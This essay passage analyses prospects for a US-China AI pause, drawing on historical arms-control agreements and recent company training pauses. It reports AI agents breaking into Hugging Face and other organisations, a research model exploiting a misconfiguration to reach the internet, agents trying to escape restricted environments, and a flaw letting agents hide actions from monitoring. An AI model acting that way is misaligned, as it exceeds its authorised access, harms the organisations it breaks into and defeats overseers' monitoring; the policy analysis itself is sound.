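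Chinese official statements address control and risk but don't propose a slower pace. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for the two countries to make sure that AI "remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry objects to limits that the United States imposes on China alone. On 1 December its spokesman accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI by restricting advanced chips and rented computing power abroad (蕭, *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*). China would probably want any pause to ease those restrictions, which people who want the United States to stay ahead consider the main source of American safety.

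### Europe and the middle powers

The European Union can decide which AI models its 450 million people may use. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft would prohibit training. Developers of such models must assess the risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. But the act doesn't cover research before release or AI built only for military use, and a company willing to give up European customers could continue training models outside the EU.

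Middle powers have more influence over hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory they need, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals. These countries could help enforce a limit on new chips, or wreck it by refusing to take part. They could do much less about new methods or chips already installed, so they would matter more under Davidson's plan to limit hardware than under Plan A's restraint of methods.

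They would find it hard to use this power against Washington. Most rely on the United States for their defence, and their factories use American technology that Washington can withhold. Acting together would help, as would offering something that both great powers needed, such as neutral inspectors or sites for data centres. But the United States and China have so far held their main talks on AI without other countries.

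### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except for what they call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term for all AI, but China's statement still uses "AI".

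| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| What the leaders agreed on military AI in November | No major military operation without human involvement | A general aim of keeping AI under human control |

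The difference in names is harmless as long as the talks cover AI in general. It could cause trouble in a treaty on superintelligence in the narrower sense, because the two sides would need to agree on which systems the treaty covered.

The channel could help prevent a war that neither side wanted. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government health data portal. If similar agents entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an American attack. A quick warning could make the truth easier to believe. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. California already requires such reports, but companies send them to the state government. China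 requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, though a model can behave dangerously without breaching a network.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that official statements also didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The agreement sets no limit on training, compute or the automation of AI research, provides for no inspections, and leaves American chip controls in place. It gives countries such as Australia no right to a warning. A government can comply fully while developing AI as fast as it can, so compliance would give the other side little evidence of whether it would honour a pause.

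Before the November meetings, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chinese commentators hoped for somewhat more. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints a post from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The post called for shared definitions of serious risk, deadlines for reporting incidents, and consequences for a side that failed to report them. Imposing those consequences would be a small first test of whether the two countries could enforce anything on each other.

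The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen produced only the understanding on military AI. Bessent described it on television the next day, but no written statement from the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that the Americans haven't explained what human involvement means. A commander might have to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. China's account mentioned no specific limits on weapons. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American version of the new understanding covers more operations than that agreement but is no easier to check. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November,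 three days before the leaders met.

The formal dialogue was a separate meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December, so it isn't clear whether it took place or what it produced.

The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade negotiations, and Bessent leads it with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's summary in Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*. This gives the dialogue senior officials who meet often, but may also make it fragile, because a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could interrupt the talks. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

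## What earlier agreements and company pauses show

If Washington and Beijing went beyond talks and negotiated limits on AI, they would be attempting something rival states have rarely managed. Coe and Vaynman point out that states have nearly always armed without agreed limits, although a deal could often leave both sides better off. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, or 2.2% of global GDP.

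Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections would expose secrets. Most of the deals that the United States and the Soviet Union signed covered weapons that each could count without the other's help. The three contests in the study, between the world wars, during the Cold War and over Iraq's weapons, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure is what the rivals spent, so it doesn't show how much money better inspections could have saved.

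In Iraq, the lack of an agreement led to war. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service, which American officials took as evidence that he was hiding weapons. He had good reason to fear for his safety, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. A government that refused to open its AI data centres might also be keeping its promises, but its rival might not believe it.

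### Battleships and bomb tests

In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build, usually in the open. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty as confident that it would soon hear of a secret one "from one source or another".

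Japan and Italy both cheated a little by building cruisers heavier than the 10,000 tons the treaty allowed. Spies couldn't easily detect the extra weight, but it didn't matter much either. The treaty ended because Japan's leaders would no longer accept a smaller navy than Britain's or America's. They gave notice in 1934 and were free of the limits two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum size, and concealed it so well that American naval intelligence underestimated its guns for most of the war.

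The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 was much less formal. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that November without signing a treaty. Each relied on its own instruments to detect the others' explosions. Air samples would reveal a test above ground, but a small underground test might pass for an earthquake, and negotiators in Geneva never agreed on how many inspections were needed to tell the two apart. At Los Alamos, the United States secretly ran experiments that released no more nuclear energy than a few pounds of explosive would, and didn't count them as tests. France, which had not agreed to stop, tested its first bomb in 1960.

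On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It had clearly been preparing while the moratorium was still in force. By the end of October it had tested the largest bomb ever built. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks, but wasn't ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April. This head start of about eight months did the Soviet Union little good, because both countries already had enough weapons to destroy each other. In AI, a head start that long would be longer than the present American lead over China.

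The moratorium had lasted 34 months. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where they were hardest to detect.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

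The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

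The Soviet state picked its staff carefully, punished informers and kept a very large programme secret for a long time. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes whistleblowers will expose a covert AI project. Most of the Soviet staff knew only fragments, but suppose 1,000 people knew enough to reveal the whole programme. For it to have an even chance of staying secret for 15 years, each person's chance of exposing it would have to be about 0.005% a year, or about a fortieth of the 0.2% used in the earlier example of a secret AI project.

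The convention is still in force, and almost every country belongs to it. This is weak evidence that the agreement works, because the convention would have survived even if several members had been cheating.

### Strategic arms treaties

The superpowers had more success limiting missiles. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, but by 1972 each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos, and Coe and Vaynman think this is why the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded. SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile.

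*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that governments have used arms control to gain an advantage as well as to make war less likely, and that the Nixon administration combined these aims in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers also used arms control to protect their joint dominance. The United States and China might have a similar motive for limiting AI, but it would give other countries less reason to help.

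The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best precedent for the verification devices engineers are now designing for data centres. It banned missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. The first round of talks failed because neither side could accept inspectors going anywhere at any time. In the second round, the Americans proposed watching one Soviet missile factory with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides knew that the sensor could miss some violations but found it good enough.

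Russia later developed a missile that the United States said broke the treaty. Washington made the accusation in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. NIPP (2026), a hawkish American think tank, complains that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Similarly, American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar in 1983, but the missile defence treaty survived for another 19 years. The United States could wait in both cases because the violations changed the military balance slowly. With an AI breakout, waiting five years to respond would be the same as not responding.

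New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021, although it left out shorter-range nuclear weapons and some of Russia's new ones, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. The pandemic had already stopped inspections, which never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. One obstacle to a replacement was that the United States was reluctant to accept another treaty that left out China, whose arsenal was growing.

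Weisiger (2024) notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that much of the discussion about arms control concerns technical challenges such as verification, and instead examines why adversaries negotiate at all. New START supports that emphasis, because its inspection system had worked for years but did not help once the two governments stopped wanting an agreement.

### Iran's nuclear programme

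The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 used much the same idea as Gan's response window. Before the deal, Iran could have made enough material for a bomb in two or three months. The deal cut Iran's centrifuges and uranium stockpile so that this would take about a year, giving other countries time to respond. In return, those countries lifted sanctions.

Inspectors closely watched Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants, but Coe and Vaynman point out that the deal did not extend this monitoring to military bases, where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Visits to those bases might also have helped the United States choose targets. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%, close to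 weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

The Iran nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges so that it would need longer to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Iran needed centrifuges to enrich uranium roughly as an AI developer needs chips to train models, so the deal gives some support for limiting chips. But the stronger side may be the first to leave such an agreement, as the United States was in this case.

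### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has been far more successful than any of these. It phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Chemical companies such as DuPont could sell substitutes. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

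There was still some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The cheaters made some money but couldn't have used it to dominate anyone, so the other members had time to find them.

AI companies have no comparable substitute to sell. MIRI's draft would still allow narrow AI, but that is a small part of what customers and investors want. Nvidia's position is the reverse of DuPont's, because a slowdown would reduce orders for its chips. Amodei and Altman say the industry needs to slow down, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

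### How closely AI resembles these cases

| Agreement | Commercial value of what it limited | How visible the activity was | How quickly cheating could pay off | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Little | High | Years | Five |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Little | High above ground, low below | Months | Three |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Little, though vaccine makers use similar equipment | Very low | Months or years | Almost every country |
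| US-Soviet and US-Russian missile treaties | Little | High for silos, lower for mobile launchers | Years | Two |
| Iran nuclear deal | Some | High at declared sites | About a year | Iran and six powers |
| Montreal Protocol | High, but with substitutes | Moderate | No decisive gain | Every UN member |
| A pause in frontier AI | Very high, without a substitute | High for large data centres, low for new methods | Months, perhaps less | Two at first |

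Aircraft between the world wars are closer to AI in commercial value than anything in the table. The same powers that limited battleships discussed limits on military aircraft but agreed on none. Factories could switch from airliners to bombers, so civilian and military production were hard to separate. AI poses the same problem because a data centre that serves customers one week can train a model the next.

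Coe and Vaynman mention a drastic solution to the similar problem with armies. The powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military, and spies could then have spotted violations easily, but the ban would have enormously harmed the economy. Davidson's preferred option, stopping the production of AI chips, would also make violations easy to spot, and it would do less economic harm because people could keep using the chips they already had.

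How easily violations can be detected depends on what an agreement limits. A data centre that uses as much power as a city is at least as easy to spot as a battleship. Research on new methods is closer to the Soviet biological weapons programme, because it can continue in ordinary laboratories under a civilian name. The record is therefore a better argument for limiting chips and large training runs than for agreements that depend on stopping research.

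AI compares worst with earlier agreements on the speed of a breakout. Japan would have needed years to gain much from breaking the naval limits, whereas in Gan's example a follower would need at most a year to catch up with a leader that had halted. Coe and Vaynman add that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons make less difference when everyone already has some. An AI agreement that let both countries keep improving slowly might likewise tolerate a larger covert project than a complete halt could.

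The small number of parties is more encouraging. Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large shared stake, and a pause between the United States and China would meet both conditions. But the number of parties would grow if other countries caught up, as has happened with nuclear weapons now that China's arsenal is growing.

Most of these agreements ended openly. Japan gave notice, the Soviet Union announced its tests, New START ran out, and the United States publicly left the Iran deal. Only the INF Treaty collapsed mainly over secret cheating. An open withdrawal from an AI pause would be less dangerous than a secret breach, because both countries could restart at the same time. But a government could prepare before withdrawing, as the Soviet Union did in 1961, and it would have more to prepare with if chips had accumulated during the pause.

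Several agreements between rivals also lasted longer than an AI pause might need to. The naval limits held for about 14 years and New START for 15, while the pause in Plan A would last five. But these agreements limited weapons that the rivals could count and that nobody else wanted to buy.

### Promises by AI companies

AI companies have a much shorter record. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

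Anthropic made the change because it had come to think that stopping alone, while others carried on, would do little good, not because of any accident or discovery. That is a reasonable view, and Anthropic's June call for a coordinated pause rested on the same argument. But the old promise lasted only until keeping it looked like a disadvantage. A company can rewrite its own policy at any time, and a rival that had relied on Anthropic's would have had no remedy.

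### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. In August it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It used the time to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI said meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

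OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, as it disclosed afterwards in *Path to Astra*, and GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers six days later. No rival seems to have stopped because OpenAI did. Anthropic announced a partial pause on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, after its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments. The rest of its training continued.

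In early September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought that agreement might be hard to reach. Later that month OpenAI again paused alone. It halted training and testing of its strongest models because a research model had exploited a faulty configuration to get some access to the internet.

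The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted no more than 11 days. OpenAI blocked internet access and found several previously unknown flaws by having teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

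OpenAI didn't tell the public that training had resumed until 23 October, more than three weeks later. That delay matters little in a voluntary pause, but under an international agreement a rival would have to know within days.

Late in September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) calls the decision one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it couldn't trust a model. It is a good sign that researchers' concerns could stop a launch, though the decision delayed a release and didn't pause training.

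Competitors kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's incident. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

### Anthropic's delayed training run

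On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that he called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. The delay is therefore a better test than OpenAI's pauses of whether a company will slow down before something goes wrong.

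Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and UA.News reports that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continue. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also about a fifth of the average American lead over China.

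Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. If Anthropic produced a new frontier model every two months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about a quarter at most, and probably less, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

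Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can tell when training starts. It adds that Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that the company's new products still came out on schedule. The prospectus makes the delay more credible, since a false statement there could have led to lawsuits. Outsiders may also be able to check more than the commentary suggests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could confirm the date if the company let them publish it.

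OpenAI responded the same day with an essay but didn't delay any training. It proposed that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and prove that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold. The thresholds might use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Rivals would therefore struggle to enforce a shared limit based on it.

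These decisions are good evidence that a company can stop some of its most valuable work for days or weeks, but very weak evidence about a pause of a year or more. None of the companies stopped all its research, each decided for itself when to resume, and no rival accepted a matching limit. OpenAI's two training pauses also followed embarrassing incidents, when the company had urgent repairs to make anyway.

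A joint pause might be illegal under current law, because the authorities could treat competitors that agreed to slow down as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. Congress could legalize such a pause for American companies, but it couldn't require Chinese companies to join.
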